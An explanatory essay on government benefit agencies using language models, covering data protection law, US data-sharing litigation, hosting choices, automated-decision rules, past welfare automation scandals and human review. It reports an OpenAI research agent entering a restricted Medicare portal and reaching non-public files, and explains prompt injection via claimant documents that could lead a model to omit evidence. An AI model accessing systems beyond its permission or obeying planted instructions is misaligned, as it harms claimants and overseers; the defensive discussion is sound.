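The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it cover public bodies at every level. When a British claimant describes their depression in a claim for Personal Independence Payment, the benefits department is the controller of that data, meaning it decides why and how to use it. A company that runs a model for the department is a processor and may use the data only as the department instructs.

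The department needs a lawful basis for each use. Consent is a poor basis, because someone who needs the money can't freely refuse. Public bodies normally rely on a task that the law gives them, and the use has to be necessary for that task. Health information is "special category" data, as is information about ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and several other characteristics. To use it, the department has to meet a second condition, such as a need arising from social security law, and in Britain it must usually have a written policy for such data.

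Purpose limitation is the closest equivalent to the American compatibility test. The department collected the account of depression to decide a claim, so it can't reuse it for an incompatible purpose. Summarising the account for the official who decides the claim is easy to justify, but training a general chatbot on thousands of such accounts is much harder to justify.

The contract must bind the processor to confidentiality and security, control its use of subcontractors, allow audits, and require it to delete or return the data when the service ends. If the supplier uses the prompts to improve its own products, it becomes a controller for that use because it has chosen the purpose itself, and it needs its own lawful basis.

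Sending data abroad requires a further safeguard, such as an official finding that the other country protects data adequately, or standard contract clauses. Even if the data is stored in London, a supplier's engineer who opens a log from Seattle may be making a transfer. American courts can also order American companies to hand over data they store overseas. The EU's General Court upheld the current EU–US data transfer arrangement in September 2025, and the challenger appealed.

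Britain loosened its data protection rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act lists further uses that count as compatible with the purpose the data was collected for, including detecting crime and collecting tax. It also allows transfers to countries whose protection is "not materially lower" than the UK's. Officials still need a lawful basis for using the data.

### American moves to combine databases

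In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "information silos". It required agencies to share and consolidate unclassified records, and to give federal officials access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. It mentioned unemployment data, so it could cover Vigil's claim. But an executive order can't override a statute, and this one applies only as far as the law allows.

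The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had already sought access to several agencies' systems. According to Fortune (2025), the administration said DOGE was targeting waste by addressing alleged fraud and upgrading technology. Unions sued over the personal data of tens of millions of people, including income, home addresses and citizenship status.

The administration mostly won the litigation over Social Security records. A judge had limited DOGE to anonymised data, handled by trained and vetted staff, according to MeriTalk. When the Fourth Circuit, an appeals court, upheld those limits, Judge Robert King found that DOGE had more access than all but a few of the agency's most trusted employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions*. The Supreme Court suspended the limits in June 2025. Two months later, the Fourth Circuit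 relied on that order when it allowed DOGE access in a similar case, according to Education Week (2025).

The full Fourth Circuit lifted the limits on DOGE's access to Social Security data in April 2026. It held that the challengers hadn't shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm without early relief, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026). The ruling decided whether the limits should apply while the case continued, and a court can refuse such limits without finding the access lawful.

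Two other rulings went against the administration. In June 2026 a judge blocked a government database of Americans' private information, according to China Daily's *US judge blocks Trump administration's database of Americans' private information* (2026). In October a New York court ruled that the federal personnel office had broken the law by disclosing millions of employees' records to DOGE. Trujillo (2026), in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, notes that the court has yet to decide the remedy. The ruling came more than a year after the disclosure and can't erase what people learned from the records.

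### How the IRS gave addresses to immigration officers

The dispute over tax records is the most useful for an agency considering automation, because the outcome depended on the details of a form. In July 2025 the IRS began processing requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people. By the time a court stopped it, the IRS had shared 47,289 records, less than 4% of that number (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*).

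Section 6103 lets the IRS give some information to agencies investigating non-tax crimes. The request must contain the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years, the legal authority and the specific reason the information is relevant. An agency must supply an address even when it is requesting one. CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* explains that this requirement limits access to people the government has already identified. But the IRS's procedure accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it wasn't a real ZIP code.

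In February 2026, the D.C. Circuit (2026) declined to block the IRS-ICE agreement because the law requires the IRS to disclose certain information when it receives a valid request. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that this information can include a taxpayer's address. In September, in a different case, the court upheld an order against the procedure the IRS had used, because requests without a real address weren't valid. An agency can therefore break the law through the software it uses to carry out a lawful agreement.

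The September ruling also criticised the IRS's procedure because it automated the review of millions of records with no individual check. The court warned of "steep civil and criminal consequences" for staff who wilfully disclose tax data unlawfully, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. No language model was involved, but an agency that let one approve such requests in bulk would invite the same criticism. A language model or a much simpler program could easily have spotted an invented ZIP code, but the procedure didn't require a check by either.

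In November 2025, the trial judge in the same case had also faulted the IRS for abandoning a policy of strict confidentiality without acknowledging the change or considering the people who had relied on it, according to the *CTR v IRS Opinion* (2025). In February 2026, a Massachusetts judge found that ICE wasn't "organizationally capable" of keeping data for criminal investigations apart from data for civil immigration enforcement, Thomson Reuters reports. If the receiving agency can't separate the two, its promise to use data for only one purpose offers little protection.

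### Three places to run a model

An agency can control some of these risks by choosing where the model runs. It can send prompts to a supplier's hosted model, use a model inside a cloud reserved for government, or run an open-weight model on machines it controls.

| | Supplier's hosted model | Government cloud | Open-weight model on the agency's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the prompts | The supplier | A cloud company, in a restricted area | The agency |
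| Who decides when the model changes | The supplier | Usually the supplier, with more notice | The agency |
| Cost | Low at first, then rises with use | Often a higher price or a fixed fee | Machines and staff, however little anyone uses them |
| Model quality | The newest models | Sometimes an older version | Limited by the machines and by which models are open |
| Main weakness | The agency can't check everything the contract promises | The agency still depends on outsiders | The agency has to secure and repair the system itself |

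In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) set out these options for governments but don't recommend one. They note that countries usually mix the options and may use commercial models for tasks that aren't sensitive. Some of the team built national models for Singapore and Switzerland, so they know the work well but may also favour building. They describe a middle course in which an agency buys a model and keeps its files in a private database. Singapore's adult-training agency analyses 30,000 customer cases a quarter this way, 62.5 times faster than before, though speed is little evidence of accuracy. The privacy benefit depends on running the model inside the controlled environment, because a hosted model receives every passage the search retrieves.

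In Colorado, Magesh and colleagues ran open-weight models in a cloud environment that the department controlled, so it didn't have to house the machines itself. Only authorised people could access the environment, and claim records stayed inside it for training, testing and use. The team designed this mainly to stop personal data leaking out, which is a different problem from an authorised employee looking up a neighbour.

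The team chose Colorado partly because it already had this environment, so a state without one would have a harder start. The confidentiality requirement ruled out the strongest hosted models of the time, but it still allowed larger models than the one in the trial. The team used a model with 70 billion parameters in the same environment to prepare the training data, while the drafting tool used one with 8 billion, which made it cheaper to run.

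The best evidence on quality comes from Portugal, where the government's chatbot covers more than 2,300 public services and runs on a large technology company's model. For *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) built a rival chatbot that runs on local machines, uses an open-weight model adapted to Portuguese, and retrieves information from the same government pages. Another model scored both chatbots' answers to 292 questions on a scale of 0 to 5.

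| System | Direct questions | Wordier questions |
|---|---|---|
| Local 70-billion model with retrieval | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| Government's commercial chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Local 70-billion model without retrieval | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Local 8-billion model with retrieval | 2.84 | 2.70 |

The first two systems perform about equally. The researchers adapted their 70-billion-parameter model from the same model that judged the answers, so the judging may have been biased towards the local answers. The drop to the third row is much larger, which suggests that a good search matters more here than the choice between these two suppliers. The local chatbot gave no useful answer to 6% of the questions it should have answered, because it wrongly classed them as off-topic.

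Speed was a bigger weakness. With ten professional graphics cards and 100 people asking at once, the 70-billion-parameter model typically took 23 seconds to write 100 tokens, or about 75 words. With 500 people, it took a minute. The 8-billion-parameter model took only a second with 100 people, but its answers were much worse. Software designed for many simultaneous users would probably narrow the gap.

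Branco and colleagues consider the cost well within reach of government agencies but don't calculate it. For a rough comparison, suppose an agency's own machines cost $400,000 a year with staff, and it would otherwise pay the hypothetical $3 per million tokens from the earlier example. An agent that costs $1.80 a case would have to handle about 222,000 cases a year before the machines were cheaper. For short questions at 0.6 cents each, the agency would need nearly 67 million a year. Few offices get that many questions, so most would pay extra to have the control that comes with their own machines.

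That control has practical value beyond privacy. Lu and colleagues note that major suppliers replace or retire models within months to about a year. An office that has tested an open-weight model on its own benefit rules can keep running it for as long as it likes. The best open-weight models are also closing the quality gap, and now trail the best commercial ones by months rather than years. The largest ones need expensive machines, though. Singapore's team cut its model from 70 billion parameters to 27 billion because users in the region found larger models too costly to run.

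A hosted model is usually the sensible choice for published guidance, which contains no personal data. For claims, a government cloud with strict contract terms will suit most agencies that lack Colorado's technical staff. An agency's own server, if badly maintained, could easily be less safe than a well-run commercial service.

### Old systems and inconsistent records

An agency with legal permission and a suitable model may still be unable to get the data out of its computer systems. The UK government's 2025 review of digital services estimated that 28% of central government systems were outdated, or "legacy", in 2024, up from 26% a year earlier. The Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that 21 of the 72 highest-risk systems still had no money for repairs.

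American agencies have similar trouble. In July 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, identified the 11 critical federal systems most in need of replacement. Eight used outdated programming languages, and seven had known security weaknesses. The government spends more than $100 billion on IT each year, about 80% of it on running and maintaining existing systems.

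These systems often have no safe way for new software to request a single record. Some transfer data only once a night, so a model could summarise Vigil's claim without the reply that arrived that morning. Staff may have to copy text by hand between two screens, which uses up the time the model saves. An agent can operate the old screens as a person would, but a small layout change may cause it to enter a date in the wrong field.

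Scanned paper causes different errors. A model might misread 3 March as 8 March on a faint photocopy of the warehouse's maintenance log, which would put the entry two days after Vigil quit. Current models read poor scans much better than older software, but they can guess a plausible date where the ink is missing. The adjudicator needs the image beside the transcription to catch these errors.

Even legible records can disagree. One system may list Teresa Vigil and another T. Vigil-Romero, with an old address and a different employer code. A model can suggest that the two are the same person, but someone has to decide which address is right, and merging the records wrongly could attach another woman's wages to Vigil's claim. Free-text fields also change meaning over the years as offices invent their own abbreviations. Cleaning such records is slow and gets little funding, and most of the benefits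 of cleaning them don't depend on AI.

### Leaks, over-broad access and documents from the public

Logs are an easy target because they hold sensitive text from many cases in one place. An agency that restricts access to its case system may still send every prompt to a monitoring tool that dozens of technicians can open. The agency should restrict access to logs as strictly as access to claims and delete them on a schedule, but keep enough to investigate complaints. These aims conflict because a log without the claimant's words may be useless when she appeals.

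Overly broad access is often an old mistake that a model makes worse. A shared folder of medical letters may have been open to the whole department for ten years, with few employees finding it. An assistant that searches everything a user may open can find it in seconds. Agents increase the risk, because a developer may give an agent one account that can read and change every claim. A safer design gives the agent only the permissions of the adjudicator it is working for, and only for the case that adjudicator has open.

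Models also have trouble separating information from instructions, since both reach them as text. A document from a member of the public may contain an instruction to the model, perhaps one that a human reader wouldn't notice. The model might follow it, for instance by leaving evidence out of a summary. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Benefit offices are unusually exposed to it because they have to accept documents from strangers who have money at stake.

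Running the model on the agency's own machines doesn't remove this risk, because the document arrives through the agency's normal intake. Developers can mark outside text as untrusted and filter it, but no known method catches every case. Limiting what a manipulated model can do is more reliable. If the model can only draft questions, the adjudicator can delete a strange one. A separate system should require a person's approval before the model sends files or changes bank details.

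### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

Agencies also have to defend themselves against other people's agents. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model that the Australian government hadn't deployed got into a restricted statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached public and non-public files, according to Coker (2026) in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

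OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that delivers Medicare payments, on 10 September, twelve weeks later. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' or clients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). This is only partly reassuring because the finding comes from the company responsible. Hollingworth reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) that the incident may have compromised three other government systems.

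Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In addition to OpenAI's delay, emails and texts reveal delays within the government, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Breaching a statistics portal does far less damage than breaching a system full of claims. The twelve weeks are more worrying, because Services Australia apparently learned of the intrusion only when OpenAI reported it, and a criminal using a similar agent wouldn't have reported it. The incident is poor evidence about the safety of models that agencies run themselves, but it strengthens the case for repairing old systems and keeping sensitive records in separate places.

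### The case for sharing more, and the case against

Some officials want agencies to share more records. Jim Clifford of the IRS told a conference in November 2026 that legal constraints on sharing data across agencies stood in the way of "really good things". Bracken reports that Clifford believes agencies now have the technology to share information safely, to serve taxpayers better and to protect them. The IRS faces about a billion attempts a month to obtain information fraudulently, and the Government Accountability Office estimates losses from tax fraud at $116 billion to $304 billion a year. Better sharing could recover only part of those losses, since another agency's files won't show income that nobody reported.

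Sharing case data could also spare people a lot of form-filling. The British government's 2025 review found that someone with a long-term health condition may have to deal with more than 40 services across nine organisations. Each may ask for the same address and diagnosis, and every repetition is another chance for a mistake that delays a payment.

Critics answer that people give information more honestly when they know where it will go. The groups that sued in Massachusetts argued that the IRS had assured immigrants for decades that it wouldn't use their tax details for immigration enforcement, and that breaking this assurance would discourage them from filing tax returns. If they were right, sharing tax data to enforce immigration law would reduce compliance with tax law. In the Fourth Circuit's 2025 case, Judge King objected in dissent to DOGE's "sudden, unfettered, unprecedented, and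 apparently unnecessary access" to sensitive data.

Language models strengthen both sides' arguments. Colorado's unemployment records since 2022 contain more than 486 million questions, answers and similar items, according to Magesh and colleagues. Nobody could read them all, but a model could search them for a fraud ring, or for every claimant who mentioned a pregnancy or an illness. Much of the privacy of old government files came from the effort of searching them, and the law gives little protection once searching becomes easy if the people doing it already have lawful access.

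The two sides agree more about letting agencies ask each other narrow questions than about combining their databases. To check Vigil's earnings, Colorado could ask another agency whether her wages passed a threshold and receive only a yes or no. It wouldn't need a copy of her tax return, and neither agency would need a combined file on everyone. Such questions would remove much of the repeated form-filling and catch many simple frauds. They work less well against organised fraud, where investigators may have to compare thousands of claims to find a shared bank account or telephone number.

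Britain has adopted a version of this approach. Under the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, the benefits department can require banks to identify accounts that receive certain benefits and appear to break the eligibility rules, such as a limit on savings. Banks have to check the accounts of people whom nobody suspects, although the department doesn't receive everyone's transactions. Whether these checks are justified depends partly on how many of the flagged accounts belong to innocent people, and on whether an official reviews each one before a payment stops.

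## Who makes the decision and who answers for mistakes

Whether a benefit refusal is legally valid can depend on whether an adjudicator spent an hour on the case or approved a model's draft in ten seconds, even though the letter looks the same. The details vary by country, but courts generally expect an official with legal authority to make the decision, based on the relevant facts and the right rule. They also expect the person affected to get notice of the case against them in time to answer it, reasons for the decision, and the chance to appeal to someone who will look at the matter afresh.

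Much of the American law on this goes back to *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 case about New York families who lost their welfare payments without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that an official must base a decision to end benefits only on the legal rules and the evidence presented, and must state the reasons. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court set out a test for how much procedure a person is owed. A judge weighs what the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce an error, how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the government. An agency that uses a language model usually knows the cost fairly well, but it can't complete the rest of the calculation unless it has measured the model's errors.

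### How a draft refusal can fail

Suppose a model drafts this decision on Teresa Vigil's claim, and an adjudicator with forty other files signs it: "You left because you were dissatisfied with your schedule. You did not report a safety defect. Your claim is denied."

Colorado law gives the decision to an official, so the adjudicator has to make up her own mind. If she signs whatever the model recommends, she arguably hasn't used that power. Australia's Federal Court faced a related problem in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). An official had typed some details into a template, and software produced a letter that appeared to let a taxpayer settle his debt for a lump sum. He paid it, and the tax office later demanded more interest. Two of the three judges ruled against him, holding that the letter contained no decision because no official had gone through the mental process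 of reaching one. Someone who relies on an approval that no official considered could lose in the same way, at least in Australia.

The draft also fails to account for the brake complaint on page nine of the warehouse's attachment and the two texts to her supervisor. An adjudicator who never opened the attachment or the texts has left out relevant evidence, even if she followed the office's procedure exactly.

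The reasons for a decision are the easiest part of the letter for a model to write, and probably the easiest to get wrong without anyone noticing. From Vigil's file, a model could convincingly justify a refusal by citing normal conditions in the trade, and just as convincingly justify an award by citing failed brakes. The reasons in the letter are useful to her only if they led to the decision. If the model wrote them afterwards, she will spend her appeal arguing against reasons that nobody used to decide her case.

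Notice can fail before the letter is written. If the questions to Vigil never mentioned the employer's account of the schedule, she had no chance to rebut it. Notice can also fail if the letter gives her the wrong deadline.

The appeal can repeat the error if the hearing officer starts from the same model's summary and misses page nine for the same reason. An appeal also helps only if it is decided in time. Magesh and colleagues cite figures from 2017 showing that injured veterans waited an average of five to seven years for the outcome of a disability appeal, and that about 7% were expected to die before receiving it.

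### The rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as explicit consent and contractual necessity. Benefit offices mostly rely on another exception, which allows such decisions when national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards.

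Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Agencies could easily avoid this rule if a single click by an employee counted as human involvement. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by holding that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a model's recommendation to refuse a benefit could fall under Article 22 if staff nearly always follow it.

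The European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22 in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal hasn't become law. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but the Parliament still had to agree its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). An earlier draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), deals mainly with when an automated decision is necessary for a contract, but benefit offices rarely decide claims under contracts.

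Britain has already changed its version. Since 5 February 2026, under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Agencies may make most such decisions, as long as they inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the decision uses health or other special category data, the agency needs either the person's explicit consent or both a legal or contractual basis and a substantial public interest. An automated refusal of a disability benefit is therefore harder to justify than one of a claim like Vigil's.

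The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can do so by regulation. It sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome. Under that test, a decision wouldn't count as entirely automated if an official could have intervened but never looked. For everyone else, "meaningful" should mean that an unused opportunity isn't enough. British benefits law is less strict about who decides, since the Social Security Act 1998 already allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation.

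The EU's AI Act regulates the system rather than the individual decision. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. The reason, given in Recital 58, is that applicants typically depend on these benefits and are in a vulnerable position towards the authority. High-risk systems must be tested, keep logs, and be overseen by trained people with the authority to intervene. People affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's part in it.

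These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system on the market by then is covered only if someone substantially modifies it later, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one modifies them. A benefits agency that installs a tool in November 2027 may therefore have well over two years before the tool must meet the high-risk duties.

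The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples of which tools would be high-risk. A tool that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit is high-risk, even if a case handler decides. So is one that flags applications for a fraud check, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular person's claim is also high-risk. A tool that summarises medical reports is exempt if the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes the underlying guidelines as a draft open for consultation, so the examples may change.

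Summarising tools are exempt from the high-risk rules only because staff are supposed to read the important parts of the original documents anyway. But agencies buy these tools so that staff don't have to read everything. An agency saves little if its staff do the reading, so it has an incentive to let them skip the check that the exemption depends on.

In the United States, the White House budget office's April 2025 memo M-25-21 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators, keep human oversight, and offer affected people a way to appeal where appropriate. Agencies can waive requirements in writing. AI is high-impact only if its output is the principal basis for a decision, so whether the requirements apply depends heavily on how an agency describes the adjudicator's role.

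States run many benefit schemes themselves, and older staffing rules may matter more there. Federal law requires public employees hired under a merit system, meaning on qualifications rather than patronage, to interview food-benefit applicants and certify who is eligible. Medicaid and unemployment insurance have comparable rules. Congress and the agencies wrote these rules to keep out political appointees and private contractors, but the rules also make it hard for a state to hand the decision to a supplier's agent. They do little to regulate how carefully the employee makes the decision.

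Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has been mandatory for new federal systems since 2020. It is the broadest of these rules because it also covers systems that only assist an official. Departments score each system on a questionnaire that assigns it one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. Requirements for notice, explanation and outside review also get stricter as the level rises.

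The table applies these rules to three ways of handling a claim like Vigil's. The entries are the author's reading, and courts have tested few of them. Of these rules, only the staffing rules bind Colorado's department, which is a state agency.

| | A system refuses the claim with nobody involved | An official follows a model's recommendation | An official relies on a model's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
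| GDPR, Article 22 | Banned unless an exception applies | Covered if she relies on it heavily | Probably not covered |
| UK 2025 Act | Allowed with safeguards | Covered if her involvement isn't meaningful | Probably not covered |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk | High-risk | Exempt if she must check the documents |
| US memo M-25-21 | High-impact | High-impact if it is the principal basis | Probably not covered |
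| US staffing rules | Probably unlawful | Lawful if she is a merit employee | Lawful |
| Canada's directive | Covered; not allowed at the top two levels | Covered | Possibly covered |

Most of the rules are weakest in the last column, although a bad summary can decide a case.

### Robodebt in Australia

Three earlier scandals show what happens when agencies automate accusations against people on benefits. None involved a language model.

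Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. The scheme divided the annual income by 26, treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight, and compared it with what they had declared.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then lost her job and correctly declared no income for the other half while on benefits. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. She appears to have hidden A$13,000, and unless she can find old payslips, she has to repay most of her benefit. Officials had used averages before, but they had usually also contacted employers. The scheme stopped most of that contact and left recipients to disprove the debt.

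According to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment on a class action, the scheme claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled in individual cases that an average couldn't prove a debt. An appeal would have put the question before a court, but the department didn't appeal or change the scheme. Complaints from recipients, press reports and an ombudsman's investigation made the problem public that year, but the scheme continued until Deanna Amato, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The government conceded in November 2019 that her debt wasn't valid.

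The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation under the first settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission heard evidence about suicides among people pursued for debts, and in 2023 it called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". An inquiry by the public service commissioner later found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times.

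### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 and let it decide fraud cases. The system looked for mismatches between claimants' and employers' records. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks, and it treated any difference between those averages and a claimant's weekly reports as a lie. It then sent the claimant a short questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If no answer came within ten days, the system could find fraud, and the state could demand up to four times the disputed amount, seize tax refunds and take part of the person's wages.

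Magesh and colleagues put the number of people falsely accused at more than 20,000, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000. A later state review, which covered more cases, found that 85% of about 40,000 fraud findings made by the system alone were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 findings in which staff took some part. The error rate was lower with staff involved, but a process that still gets nearly half of its fraud findings wrong isn't much of a safeguard.

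Lawyers noticed the pattern when clients came to them facing accusations that nobody at the agency could explain. A federal lawsuit and press reports followed in 2015, and the agency stopped the automatic findings that year. It refunded about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that victims could sue the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement a few months later, when some victims had been waiting nearly nine years.

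### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare costs and checked the claims later. It applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, so a parent who had missed a signature or failed to prove a small part of her own contribution could have to repay the whole benefit, which might be tens of thousands of euros. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency.

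From 2013, a model trained on past cases gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials weren't told why an application had scored highly, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the score.

A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 called the result an "unprecedented injustice". The number of affected parents was first estimated at about 26,000, and the number of recognised victims has since risen above 40,000. A lawyer for some of the families, the national ombudsman, two journalists and two members of parliament had brought the case to light over several years. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory and fined the tax authority. The government promised each victim at least €30,000, but many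 waited years for a full assessment of their losses.

Parents could appeal throughout, and many did, but this gave them little protection because the highest administrative court upheld the agency's all-or-nothing interpretation of the law until October 2019. The court later acknowledged its part in the scandal.

### What carries over to language models

The agencies in Australia and Michigan could easily send accusations that were hard to answer, and they counted silence as an admission. These practices are the closest parallels to what an agency could do with a language model. The scandals also show that a successful appeal may change little beyond the individual case. A tribunal corrected one Robodebt after another while the scheme kept producing them. An agency that uses a model therefore needs someone whose job is to check other cases for the same mistake after each successful appeal.

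A more capable model wouldn't have prevented these scandals, and if instructed to average incomes, it would have raised unlawful debts more efficiently. People chose income averaging and the all-or-nothing rule, and defended them after warnings.

A language model's errors would be less consistent, though. Robodebt made the same mistake every time, so once a court had rejected averaging, the government could search its records for every debt based on it and work out the refunds. A language model might handle Vigil's claim correctly and miss the crucial page in the next one. Suppose a model causes 2% of an office's 50,000 refusals to be wrong, with no visible pattern. Staff would have to reread all 50,000 files to find the 1,000 people affected. At 20 minutes a file, this would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten person-years. The victims would also find it harder to bring a class action,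 because they would have no single unlawful rule in common.

A language model can use evidence that the older systems didn't use, such as a payslip or a letter explaining that a job ended in December. An agency could also ask it to look for reasons why an apparent debt might be wrong. Of the three older systems, the Dutch risk model is the most like current AI, since it learned from data and gave officials no reasons. A language model can give reasons, but they may not accurately describe how it produced the score.

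### Documented language-model errors

The best-known error so far was in a report rather than an individual's case. Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, found that it cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from the judgment in Amato's case. Deloitte repaid part of the fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations hadn't changed.

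That may be true, but it is hard to be confident in a team's conclusions about the fairness of automated penalties when the team didn't open its own references. Checking a reference takes a couple of minutes. Deloitte's reviewers and the department's officials could have done this, but an outside reader did it instead.

Other invented material has reached official decisions. Two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew orders in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out serious errors, and later confirmed that an intern and a law clerk had used AI tools on the drafts. Both drafts had gone out without the usual checks. In Britain, West Midlands Police supplied information to a safety group that barred an Israeli football club's fans from a match in Birmingham in November 2025. The information included a game against West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable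 first told MPs that the force didn't use AI and that the error came from an ordinary web search. In January 2026 he corrected this and said the error came from Microsoft's Copilot.

These are anecdotes, and they give no error rate. Someone outside the organisation found each mistake because the document was public or the other side had a lawyer. An invented sentence could easily stay in an internal file if the claimant had no lawyer. Current models invent references much less often than GPT-4o did, but that may also make people less inclined to check. In each of these cases, the organisation that issued the document had to answer for it. Courts are unlikely to accept that a chatbot was to blame. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, which had suggested it wasn't responsible for what its website's chatbot had told a passenger.

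### Whether staff can really review the output

Nearly all of these rules depend on a person checking the model. Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the Agriculture Department, called this "untenable" in October 2026. Will reports that Rojas wants AI tools to do the work "and then report back to us". He would give agents "minimal privileges" and let them run without a person only in an agency with good risk management, a thorough analysis of its networks and a buffer zone between its systems and the outside. Software would continuously monitor the networks and tools.

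Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, defended human review at the same event on grounds of responsibility. According to Will, he compared using AI to handing a child a gun, where the adult still has to answer for what happens.

Both men were talking about IT and security, and Rojas's proposal makes more sense there than in benefit decisions. Monitoring software can detect an agent that opens a forbidden database or sends out a thousand files. It wouldn't detect the error in the letter refusing Vigil's claim, because the letter is an ordinary document going to the right address. Someone or something has to compare the letter with the evidence. Minimal privileges work better for benefit decisions than monitoring does, because a model that can only draft a refusal can't stop anyone's payment by itself.

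Rojas is right about the shortage of staff, however, and models should be compared with real officials rather than ideal ones. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 44% of food-benefit denials are incorrect, along with 20–40% of decisions in a federal workers' compensation scheme. A rushed human reviewer can also introduce errors. In the randomised experiments, staff sometimes followed wrong advice and rejected right advice. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies can make matters worse by giving agencies an excuse to use flawed tools. Before an agency starts using a tool, he would require it to justify using the tool at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

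That seems a reasonable demand, and it is possible to be specific about what a working check needs.

Time is the most obvious requirement. An adjudicator with a seven-hour day and 70 recommendations to sign off has six minutes for each. If a file takes 20 minutes to read properly, she can read only 21 a day. If 21 of the 70 recommendations were refusals, she could check all of those and let the approvals through without reading them. This would protect claimants from the most damaging error. It would also let through some payments that people weren't entitled to, and the agency might later demand the money back, which is how the trouble in Australia and Michigan began.

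She also needs to know the subject well enough to disagree. A new employee who has never seen a hazardous-conditions claim has no obvious reason to question a fluent paragraph about normal conditions in the trade. An office that uses models for the easy cases may slowly lose this knowledge, because its staff used to learn from those cases.

The reviewer has to see the underlying evidence. The Dutch officials who checked high-scoring files didn't know what had raised the score. For Vigil, the reviewer needs the maintenance log and the texts, ideally with a link from each sentence of the draft to the page it relies on. Links don't show what the draft leaves out, so for refusals it may be safer for the adjudicator to record her own view of the file before seeing the recommendation, though this is slow and removes most of the time saving.

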